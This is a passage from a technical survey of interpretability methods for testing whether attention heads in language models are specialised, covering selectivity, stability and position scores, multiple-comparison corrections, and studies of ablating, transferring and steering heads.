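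On the new prompts, the researcher checks whether the head's largest average effect in any family meets the minimum size that matters. A head with an effect of 0.02 on clock times and 0.7 on factual questions is active, even though its main effect is outside the target family. The minimum depends on the model's normal score, since an effect of 0.3 is a tenth of a logit difference of 3 but more than half of a logit difference of 0.5. If the effect falls below the minimum, the researcher removes the head together with any likely backups before calling it inactive.

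The last step is to compute three scores: the margin between the target family and the worst control, the effect's spread across wordings divided by its average, and the share of the effect at the decision token. The second and third are ratios, so they are unreliable for a head with almost no effect.

Some tests will have no valid result, for example because the model fails one of the wordings or scores near chance on a control family. Quirke fixes validity checks in advance for some experiments, and a run that fails them counts neither for nor against the claim. Quirke also reports how large an undetected effect could be. In one experiment, Quirke tried to make Qwen swap addition and subtraction inside sums such as (a + b) × c by adding a direction to its internal state. The model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 attempts, so Quirke concludes that the true rate is probably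 below 10.9%, well under the 30% reference rate chosen beforehand. By the same reasoning, if removing a head spoils none of 25 control answers, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 14%.

### Cut-offs from random heads

One way to set a cut-off for the margin is to measure it for random heads in the same layer as the candidate. The comparison is fair because these heads receive the same input and have the same number of layers after them. The cut-off can then be the value that only 5% of them exceed.

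A layer of 32 heads has only 31 others to compare with, so this method can't show that a head is rarer than 1 in 32. Groups of heads don't have this limit, because there are about 200,000 ways to choose five heads from 32. For a group, the researcher can compute

p = (1 + number of random groups with a margin at least as large) / (1 + number of random groups)

If none of 999 random groups matches the candidate group, p is 0.001.

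Random heads are easy to beat, however, because many heads do little. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, show why a second kind of control is useful. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 336 heads, on 32 short word problems, first with a prompt example that included reasoning and then with one that gave only an answer. They copied head outputs from the first run into the second and selected the heads that moved the model's prediction closest to its prediction in the first run.

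With reasoning, the model normally solved 21 of the 32 problems. It solved none after the selected heads were removed, and 12 after the same number of random heads were removed. Dura and colleagues then repeated the selection using random activations instead of real ones, and removing the heads chosen this way left the model solving only 4. They explain that this selection finds heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Most of the damage could therefore come from fragile heads with no particular connection to reasoning. A researcher can guard against this by using both random heads and known fragile heads as controls.

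### Correcting for many heads

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. If none of them affected a task, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 51. The largest measured effect could also look impressive. If each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, it would typically be about 0.065.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,024 heads, each p-value must be below about 0.00005, which requires an effect of about 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.6. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it will miss many real effects.

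The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

where k is its place in the order and m is the number of tests. The researcher then keeps the first k heads. With 1,024 heads, the tenth-smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0005 for the top ten to pass on that basis. On average, no more than about 5% of the heads selected this way should be false positives. Quirke applies this correction to later experiments on directions in the residual stream, but acknowledges that the earlier tests of heads lack complete correction.

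Screening heads on one set of prompts and testing the candidates on a second greatly reduces the multiple-comparisons problem. If five candidates pass the screen, the second set requires only five tests, and the Bonferroni limit rises to 0.01, or about 2.3 standard errors. The p-values should come from the variation between prompts. Comparing a head with the other 1,023 could never give a p-value below about 0.001, so no head could pass the Bonferroni limit for the full screen.

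With enough prompts, even an effect of 0.01 will be statistically significant in any of these tests, so the researcher still needs the minimum effect to rule out effects too small to matter.

### Four invented heads

The table applies the procedure to four invented heads. The researcher has measured each on new prompts, under four wordings of the target task.

| Head | Effects under four wordings | Average | Largest control effect | Margin | Spread ÷ average | Share at decision token |
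|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.8, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Suppose the researcher requires an average effect of at least 0.3, a margin of at least half the average effect, a spread of at most 0.3 times the average, and a share of at least 0.5 at the decision token. All four heads have a large enough average effect.

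Head A passes every test, so it is specialised on the strict reading.

Head B passes on selectivity and position, but it is template-bound because almost all of its effect comes from the first wording. If the model answers correctly under all four wordings, the researcher can say only that the head matters for prompts phrased like the first. If the model fails on the other three, the head's small effects there are not evidence about the head, and the researcher needs better paraphrases before reaching a verdict.

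Head C is diffuse, even though it has the same average effect as B and is much more stable. Removing it does nearly as much damage to a control family as to the target, and only a fifth of its effect falls at the decision token.

Head D is the most selective of the four and as stable as A, but it does almost nothing at the decision token, so the researcher needs to check its effects at the other positions. If 85% of the effect falls at the starting time in a clock-time question, D is specialised and acts earlier in the prompt. If the effect is spread thinly over twenty tokens, D is still selective and stable, but it fails even the looser position test.

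Four wordings give only a rough estimate of spread. If the effects under different wordings follow a normal distribution, the true spread for head A could plausibly lie between 0.05 and 0.30, and the upper end is at the cut-off. Testing eight or ten wordings would narrow this range considerably.

### A single score, gates or a profile

A researcher could reduce the three results to one number by first putting them on a common scale: the margin divided by the average effect, 1 minus the relative spread (or 0 if that is negative), and the share at the decision token. The table shows the product and the mean of these three numbers for each head. Head E is an extra case whose effect is the same in every family and wording and always occurs at the decision token.

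| Head | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| B | 0 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| E | 0 | 0.67 |

The product ranks D next to C, although one is highly selective and the other is diffuse. The mean ranks E above D, although E has no selectivity at all. Different weights would change the order again, and there is no obvious way to choose them. A combined score can help to rank candidates for further tests, but it doesn't show why a head scored badly.

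Ordered gates keep that reason because the researcher applies the tests one after another and labels the head by the first test it fails. This also saves work, since the researcher doesn't have to rewrite prompts for a head that fails on selectivity. But a gate treats heads just above and just below a cut-off very differently. A series of gates can also reject truly specialised heads. If such a head had a 90% chance of passing each of four independent checks, it would pass all four only 66% of the time.

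The three checks are not independent, because they all use E. If the head's measured effect is too high by chance on one set of prompts, its margin goes up and its relative spread usually goes down, so it is more likely to pass the checks on both. Passing all three checks is therefore weaker evidence than passing three separate experiments.

A profile reports all the measurements and gives the label last. For head D, it might be "average effect 1.0 on clock-time questions, between 0.9 and 1.1 under four wordings, at most 0.05 in any control family, 85% at the starting time and 5% at the last token". Readers can then apply a stricter cut-off if they prefer one. It is most useful to use gates to decide which tests to run and to publish the profile with the label.

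### The gates in Spectral Circuit Analysis

Spectral Circuit Analysis, the method Zhang and colleagues use to rank heads from paraphrases, also has a set of ordered gates, which illustrate how such a system works on a real model and where it can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues applied the gates to twelve tasks and 168 units in GPT-2 small, consisting of its 144 heads and 24 weight matrices from its MLP layers.

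If two tasks use a unit for the same operation, the strongest directions in the gradients of its weights should be similar for both. The method scores the overlap from 0 to 1, where 1 means that one set of directions contains the other. It then weights the overlap by the unit's importance for both tasks:

w = √(importance for task 1 × importance for task 2) × overlap

For each task, the most important unit of each type has an importance of 1. A unit with an importance of 0.9 for one task and 0.01 for another has a w of at most 0.095, however similar the directions are.

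The gates then apply in a fixed order:

1. A unit is universal if its combined w over all pairs of tasks is in the top 10% of units.
2. Otherwise, it belongs to a family if its score within that family of tasks exceeds 95% of the scores from other families and beats each of the unit's own scores in other families by at least 0.05.
3. Otherwise, it is specific to one task if that task's importance exceeds the runner-up's by a ratio in the top 10% of units, and its w with every other task is no higher than the median.
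4. Any unit that passes none of these gates is mixed.

The method takes the families as an input, so Zhang and colleagues ran the gates with two sets of families and two ways of combining the w's. They counted a label only if all four runs agreed, which is a good precaution for any verdict that depends on arbitrary choices.

Because the cut-offs are based on percentages, about 17 of the 168 units will always pass the universal gate, even in a model where the tasks share almost nothing. The gates can therefore rank units within a model but can't show how much of the model is universal.

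Zhang and colleagues checked the labels with a separate intervention. They projected the residual stream onto the directions of a group of units and measured the change in the logit difference, which they call lift. They compared each group's lift with that of random groups of the same size. The table gives the lift for some of the groups.

| Group | Units | Lift on its own tasks | Largest change on another task |
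|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 9 | 0.86 to 4.51 on all twelve tasks | – |
| Number comparison | 2 | 0.32, 0.40 | −0.50 (indirect objects) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 2 | 0.53, 0.62, 0.80 | 2.20 (gender bias) |
| Country facts | 1 | 0.59, 0.82 | −0.11 (professions) |
| Indirect objects | 6 | 0.67 | −0.53 (coloured objects) |
| Professions | 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 (coloured objects) |

The nine universal units are all heads in the first three layers, and they help with every task. The heads with a family or task label are in the last five layers, and the four layers before those have none. Six of the heads that the gates marked as specific to indirect object identification, including two name movers and three S-inhibition heads, belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped by hand. This overlap is encouraging because the gates did not use the known circuit.

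This pattern may not hold in other models. In Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, the first five layers had no labelled heads. The universal heads were in layers 9 and 10, counting from 0, and the evidence from the intervention was marginal. A head's layer is therefore not a reliable way to classify the head without testing it.

The lifts also make some labels look doubtful. The two subject–verb heads have a much larger effect on a task that tests whether "he" or "she" follows an occupation than on any agreement task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model reuses these heads to link a pronoun to its subject. If so, the heads may do one job that is broader than verb agreement. The subject–verb label would still fail a selectivity test that used the pronoun task as a control.

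Zhang and colleagues write that the number-comparison pair had no notable effect on the other ten tasks, but their detailed results show significant differences from random groups on four of them. The largest of these changes, −0.50 on indirect objects, is bigger than the gain on either number task.

The profession head shows why gates need a minimum effect. Its lift on professions is only 0.05, but it lies 5.4 standard deviations from the average of random groups. The universal heads have a lift of 1.34 on coloured objects, about 27 times as large, but it lies less than 3 standard deviations from the average of their random groups. The number of standard deviations depends on how much the random groups vary, so a tiny effect can score high. The gates use only importance relative to other units, so a unit that barely matters can still count as task-specific.

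### A head that passes two tests and still gets the wrong label

Head L23H12 in Qwen shows how a favourable profile can support the wrong claim. In Quirke's screen, removing this head lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by 0.258, which cut their probability to about 77% of its normal value. The largest drop on any control was 0.088, about a third as much. Nearly all of the head's effect came at the answer positions. It would pass the invented example's cut-offs for selectivity and position, but nobody has tested its stability, because Quirke used a fixed template for each family.

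Another experiment seemed to support the same conclusion. Quirke copied the outputs of the five selected arithmetic heads at the last four tokens from one prompt into another. The correct answer then ranked first 88% of the time, down from 97%. When Quirke left L23H12 out of the group, the figure stayed at 97%, so this head was responsible for nearly the whole effect.

The larger follow-up test contradicted the label, because ablation spoiled answers in the worst-hit control about as often as in arithmetic. If the threefold difference from the screen had carried over directly, ablation would have spoiled those control answers only a third as often. Quirke attributes the arithmetic damage to L23H12 alone in one place and to the group of five heads in another, so the head's own share is uncertain. The estimate is also imprecise, since 11 errors in 120 prompts are compatible with a true rate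 of about 5% to 16%. The result doesn't rule out a slight preference for arithmetic, but it removes the evidence for a strong one.

When Quirke ablated the group, plausible wrong answers became more likely. This fits Quirke's reading of L23H12 as a head that supports the correct answer without doing the arithmetic. Such a head would naturally help with clock times too.

The original screen already included clock times among its controls, so a better choice of families would not have prevented the mistake. Repeating the screen's log-probability measurement on new prompts, and counting changed answers on those same prompts, could show whether the new prompts or the new score caused the different result. If the head's selectivity depends on the score, the verdict should include which score was used.

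### Different metrics select different heads

The choice of score also affects which heads get tested. Dura and colleagues selected heads with two metrics for each word problem. One compares the model's full prediction distribution with its distribution when it reasons step by step. The other measures how much of the logit gap the patch recovers between the correct answer and its strongest rival. They took the three best heads for each part of speech in the reasoning text, such as nouns or numbers, and merged the lists.

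The table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting sets. It also shows how many heads two sets of 12 would share at each value.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Heads shared by two sets of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Two metrics, same problem | 0.56 | about 9 |
| Logit metric, activations from the same or another problem | 0.44 | about 7 |
| Two metrics, random activations | 0.08 | between 1 and 2 |

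Dura and colleagues describe the first figure as substantial overlap. It is far above chance, since two random sets of 12 from 336 heads would share fewer than one head on average. It is less reassuring for a claim about one head, because about a quarter of the heads on one list would be missing from the other, even though the model and the problem are the same. The two metrics agree better on layers, with an index of 0.70.

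The selected heads also changed from problem to problem. A typical set for one problem had about a dozen heads, but across the 32 problems, each method that used real activations selected 89 to 99 different heads, over a quarter of those in the model. A few heads, such as head 10 in layer 14, recurred often.

Despite these differences, removing the heads chosen by either metric did similar damage. With reasoning, the model solved none of the 32 problems without one set of heads and two without the other. A group of heads can therefore pass an ablation test even if many of its members would change under another metric. A researcher who screens with two metrics can test every head that either one selects on the second set of prompts. Each extra candidate adds only a few ablations and makes the multiple-testing correction slightly stricter.

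## What does the label "specialised" allow one to predict?

A researcher who calls a head specialised in clock times might make three predictions. Removing the head should worsen the model's answers about clock times (necessity). Turning its output up or down should make clock times more or less common in the model's answers (control). Copying its output from a question about adding hours into one about subtracting them should make the model add (transfer). The selectivity, stability and position tests all start from E, so by themselves they support only the prediction about necessity.

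### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Quirke tested transfer with heads that the ablation screen had selected. The prompts came in pairs with the same template, candidate answers and answer format but opposite requests, such as the largest of four numbers and the smallest of the same four. Quirke patched the heads' outputs from one prompt (the source) into the other (the target). If the heads carry the instruction "pick the largest", the model should now give the source's answer to the target question. A rise in that answer's log-probability isn't enough, because it shows only that the copied output has some effect. The test also requires the model's top answer to change, and to change more than it does under these controls:

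- **Same computation:** the source and target ask for the same operation in prompts that differ in other ways, so there is no new operation to transfer.
- **Same answer:** the source needs a different operation but has the same answer as the target, which shows whether the patch carries an answer instead of an operation.
- **Matched random:** a random change of the same size shows how much any disturbance would move the scores.
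- **Same prompt:** the target receives its own outputs back, which should change nothing.

Qwen's clock-time questions seemed likely to depend on specialised heads. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct time by 1.875, but lowered it by only 0.486 for the most affected control. The leading head, L0H0, acts mainly while the model processes the prompt, which is when the model would have to detect whether to add or subtract. When Quirke copied this head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question, the log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable.

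A control undermines this as evidence that the head carries "add". When both prompts asked for the same operation, the source's answer rose by 1.338, or about 3.8 times, and the model ranked the correct answer first 50% of the time instead of 62.5%. Impossible answers also became more probable. Quirke concludes that the patch moved the general context of the source prompt, not the operation.

The other results failed in different ways. The table gives one result for each of five combinations of model and family.

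| Model and family | Heads copied | Change in log-probability of source's answer | Top answers changed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | +1.209 | not reported | Same computation: +1.338 |
| Llama, digits | all five | +0.160 | 1.3% | Same property: about 0 |
| Llama, compare | L8H11 | −0.210 | 0% | Same prompt: about 0 |
| Mistral, compare | all five | +0.088 | 9.9% | Same answer: more damage than the patch |
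| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | +0.001 | 0% | – |

Llama's digit heads did better than their control but rarely changed the answer. Mistral's comparison heads changed the most answers of any reported set, and the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranked first fell from 73.0% to 64.5%. That share fell further with the same-answer control, from 72.5% to 60.0%, so the changed answers are not evidence that a comparison was transferred.

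Quirke ran the test with full controls in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and gives detailed results for 6. None showed clean transfer. The detailed results omit figures for the matched-random control, so they don't show how much of the movement came simply from disturbing the model. They also lack complete confidence intervals.

The test that came closest to success used a few directions inside another Qwen head, L14H15, that respond to order among numbers, letters, dates and times. Adding them to the residual stream at three increasing strengths raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222. A real mechanism would produce a steady rise like this, but same-answer controls moved by similar amounts. Even the greatest strength changed none of the answers on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided.

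### Could the test have detected a transfer?

A negative result means little if the method could never have produced a positive one, so Quirke tried it on states known to carry a task. One was a function vector in Qwen, built from worked examples of a comparison task. Adding it to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%, but when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the success rate stayed at zero.

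Quirke trained three copies of a tiny two-layer transformer to add and subtract digits, to test whether an intervention could ever override an explicit request. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the requested operation in a compact form at a single position. In that copy, adding the direction for the operation that was not requested raised the rate of answers matching that operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random direction of the same size.

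Neither control tests whether a head's output can override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model, which is the case that matters most here. Both used the residual stream, and the only successful override was in one copy of a toy model. The failed transfers could therefore mean either that the heads carry no reusable operation or that this method can't make one override the prompt.

Experiments on other heads suggest that transfer depends heavily on the target prompt. Yang and colleagues' lexical task heads did transfer to prompts that state no task. Opiełka and colleagues' causal heads transferred even to prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations, where "sweet" rose from 2% to become the most likely answer to "salty". Opiełka's group tried several strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best for each model, whereas Quirke replaced outputs at their normal strength.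 Even so, transfer seems easier when the prompt leaves the task unstated or ambiguous than when it contradicts the copied state.

### Turning heads up and down

In some experiments, researchers can influence what a model writes by changing the outputs of a small set of heads. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) selects these heads using the directions in the model's final vector that raise the score of each token in the vocabulary. For a concept such as countries, the method approximates each head's outputs using only the directions for country names, then ranks the heads by how much of the variation in their outputs this explains. The researchers multiply the outputs of the top heads by −1 to suppress the concept or by 5 to enhance it. As a baseline, they do the same to ten random sets of heads that match the selected set's number of heads in each layer.

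In Mistral-7B, flipping the sign of the top 8 country heads (0.8% of the total) noticeably lowered scores on trivia questions whose answer was a country, while scores on other questions fell more gradually. Flipping random sets of heads had no significant effect. Flipping heads chosen by a simpler method, the average score they gave to country names, hurt performance on both kinds of question equally, so that method found important heads but not selective ones.

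The clearest results come from image captions. The table shows the frequency of each concept's words in captions by LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images and text, divided by their normal frequency.

| Concept | Heads | Chosen heads × −1 | Random heads × −1 | Chosen heads × 5 | Random heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| Colours | 32 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 2.44 | 0.96 |
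| Sentiments | 8 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 4.13 | 1.00 |
| Sentiments | 32 | 0.03 | 1.18 | 4.57 | 1.02 |
| Quantity | 8 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Quantity | 32 | 0.09 | 1.04 | 1.61 | 0.93 |

A standard measure of caption quality stayed at 80% or more of its normal value in all the runs with chosen heads. For example, when the colour heads were flipped, the caption of a dachshund in a pink sweater left out "pink" and was otherwise unchanged. Eight heads were enough for sentiments but not for quantity, so the number of heads needed for control depends on the concept.

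Basile and colleagues also found that flipping 32 heads in Mistral-7B cut the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. Flipping randomly chosen sets of heads raised the number by 13% on the first set of prompts and lowered it by 5% on the second.

The image classification results show that a label can be too narrow even when the chosen heads clearly matter. Flipping heads chosen for reading handwritten digits or house numbers also damaged traffic-sign recognition, probably because many signs contain numbers. Flipping 32 random heads reduced traffic-sign accuracy too, to 88% of its normal level in LLaVA-NeXT-7B but to only 41% in Gemma3-12B and 38% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

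These interventions are stronger than ablation, since flipping the sign changes a head's output by twice as much as setting it to zero, and multiplying by 5 changes it by four times as much. A head with a small E could therefore still give strong control. Since the method selects heads that write towards particular words, scaling them is expected to change how often those words appear. Amplifying the quantity heads turned "Two women walking dogs on leashes" into "Three people walking two dogs on leashes". The new caption has more number words, but this doesn't show that the heads count anything.

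### Using one task's heads for another

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, test reuse directly. ("ICL" stands for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt.) For each task, they recorded every head's output at the last token of 50 prompts with ten worked examples each, and averaged it. They then ran the model on prompts without examples and gave each head a gate α between 0 and 1, which mixed the average t into the head's normal output o:

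o ← (1 − α) o + α t

Training adjusted only the gates, to make the right answers more probable. In Llama 3.1 8B, most gates ended close to 0 or 1, and about half of the heads had gates above 0.5. Across 57 short tasks, the model scored 9.9% without examples. Replacing the outputs of high-gate heads raised this to 88.9%, while replacing the outputs of low-gate heads lowered it to 3.7%.

To test whether the choice of heads is specific to a task, the researchers kept the recorded outputs of the task under test but used the heads chosen for another task. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

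| Task tested | Its own heads | Best list from another task | Worst list from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the adjective from five words | 94.3% | 96.7% (the adjective from three words) | 3.3% (the verb from three words) |
| Pick the verb from five words | 98.1% | 98.6% (the verb from three words) | 1.0% (the adjective from three words) |
| Alphabetically first of five words | 84.8% | 42.4% (first of three) | 5.7% (last of five) |
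| Alphabetically last of five words | 39.0% | 31.4% (last of three) | 0.0% (first of five) |
| English to French | 81.2% | 80.7% (English to German) | 34.0% (a person's instrument) |

A list of heads chosen for one translation task also works for another, so those tasks seem to share important heads. But the list chosen for picking verbs almost completely fails for picking adjectives, though the two tasks look nearly the same. Similar-looking prompts are therefore a poor basis for predicting whether a list can be reused.

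This evidence concerns sets of roughly 500 heads, not single specialised heads. If two tasks' lists each contained a random half of the heads, the lists would share about half their entries. Park and colleagues also started every gate at 0.5 and, unlike Nam and colleagues, added nothing to push it open or closed, so a high gate value doesn't show that a head matters.

The low-gate heads are also a weaker baseline than random ones, because training had marked them as unhelpful. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which steers models that face conflicting instructions, found that steering the heads its method had rejected did worse than steering a random half of all heads, and in some settings worse than no steering. Park and colleagues did patch random heads in a preliminary experiment, and accuracy depended strongly on which heads they replaced.

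### When random heads work as well

Successfully steering a behaviour through certain heads doesn't show that the model normally uses them for that behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrates this with truthfulness. It starts from inference-time intervention, a known method that trains a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to the outputs of the heads with the most accurate classifiers. In Alpaca-7B, steering the best 16 of 1,024 heads worked much better than steering random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

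They then replaced the fixed vector with one trained for whichever heads they were steering. The random sets now often did as well as the chosen heads, and about as well as the same training without restriction to particular heads. When they repeated this with 24 single heads drawn at random, five matched the unrestricted training, though none of the five had an accurate classifier. The chosen heads' original advantage had come largely from how the method built its vectors.

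This result undermines the captioning experiments less. An optimised vector can make a head carry information it never produces on its own, but multiplying a head's output can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the head already writes. Multiplication is therefore better evidence of what the head normally does. If a random head writes nothing about colours, multiplying its output can't amplify colour information.

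Other methods choose heads by what information can be read out of them, which poorly predicts whether steering those heads will control the model's behaviour. *RealControlBench* (2026) used inference-time intervention to make a model end its response in a fixed way. On the validation examples, 650 heads classified this behaviour perfectly, so the choice of 48 heads to steer depended on how the method broke ties. Steering them succeeded 0.0% of the time. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), heads chosen because their outputs separated correct from incorrect reasoning had no consistent advantage over random heads on 512 problems. Quirke could read the prompt family from the selected heads with 76–93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well.

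Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested the same heads for both necessity and control. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, they selected sets of 100 heads (about 9% of the total) that attend to the relevant part of an image. To test necessity, they stopped a set from attending to the image. To test control, they forced the set to attend to either the correct picture or a wrong one in a grid of four, and compared the results.

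The most necessary set had a necessity score of 0.126, meaning that blocking it lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.126 more when the image was relevant than when it was not. It scored higher than all 250 random sets from the same layers, which averaged −0.001. On control it scored 0.148, about the same as the average of 0.147 for 20 random sets. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84 on control, so a researcher who compared the chosen heads with only one of them could have found the chosen heads much better or much worse than random. The steering was also extremely strong, and a pilot with weaker steering suggests that several of the chosen sets then differ from random ones.

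### Why the results are compatible

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of every clock time whenever a question asks for one. Removing it lowers all the clock times by 1.0 relative to other words and doesn't affect arithmetic or factual questions. The head is selective, and its effect stays the same when the question is reworded. Multiplying its output by 5 adds another 4.0 to every clock time, so the model mentions times more often. But copying its output from a question that adds hours to a time into one that subtracts them changes nothing, because the head adds 1.0 to every clock time in both. The head is necessary and can be used to control the model's output, but it carries no operation that could transfer between questions.

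Conversely, a head may transfer without being necessary. If two redundant heads both carry the instruction "add", removing one does nothing, but copying either one's output into a prompt that leaves the operation open could still make the model add. A screen that keeps only heads with a large E could therefore discard the heads that transfer best.

### Which test supports which prediction

Selectivity predicts which tasks the model will do worse on when someone removes the head. It should also help predict the side effects of turning the head up or down, because a head that matters to several families will probably disturb all of them. Basile and colleagues' comparison of country questions with other questions suggests this. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also found that steering a few heads tied to a persona or style degraded the text much less than steering the whole residual stream. But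 nobody appears to have checked whether a head's margin or ratio predicts the size of the side effects. *LocUS* (2026) notes that earlier work on steering individual heads based its evaluation on a single property.

Stability predicts whether removing a head will still do damage on untested prompts. The prediction can hold even when the prompt format changes a lot. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that removing heads chosen with symbolic yes/no prompts in Pythia-410M lowered accuracy on a natural-language task more than removing random sets of the same size from the same layers. For transfer, the stability of the head's output matters more than the stability of E, as Opiełka and colleagues showed by comparing causal heads with heads that encode a relation consistently.

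Position sensitivity predicts where an intervention will work. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked their most necessary set of heads from attending to the image at just the question and answer options, the necessity score was 0.140, as large as when they blocked it everywhere. Blocking it only at the last token gave a score of 0.000. But position sensitivity doesn't predict transfer. Quirke tried the heads and groups that act mainly while the model reads the prompt, where a reusable instruction would most likely be, and all eight representative cases failed.

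No study seems to have scored many heads for selectivity, stability and position sensitivity, then edited, amplified and transferred each one to see whether the scores predict the results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raised a similar question about factual knowledge in MLP layers. It pointed out that a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that edits work better in layers with stronger evidence of storing the fact, or that this layer is the best one to edit.

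The available experiments also cover a narrow range of conditions. Quirke tested only small models, with one fixed template per family. Basile and colleagues used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, trivia answers of one to three words and captions of one sentence. Park and colleagues improved accuracy in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but did not test multi-step reasoning or long texts. A head that reliably removes colour words from a one-line caption might not do so over several pages, where the model can also pick up the colour from its own earlier sentences.
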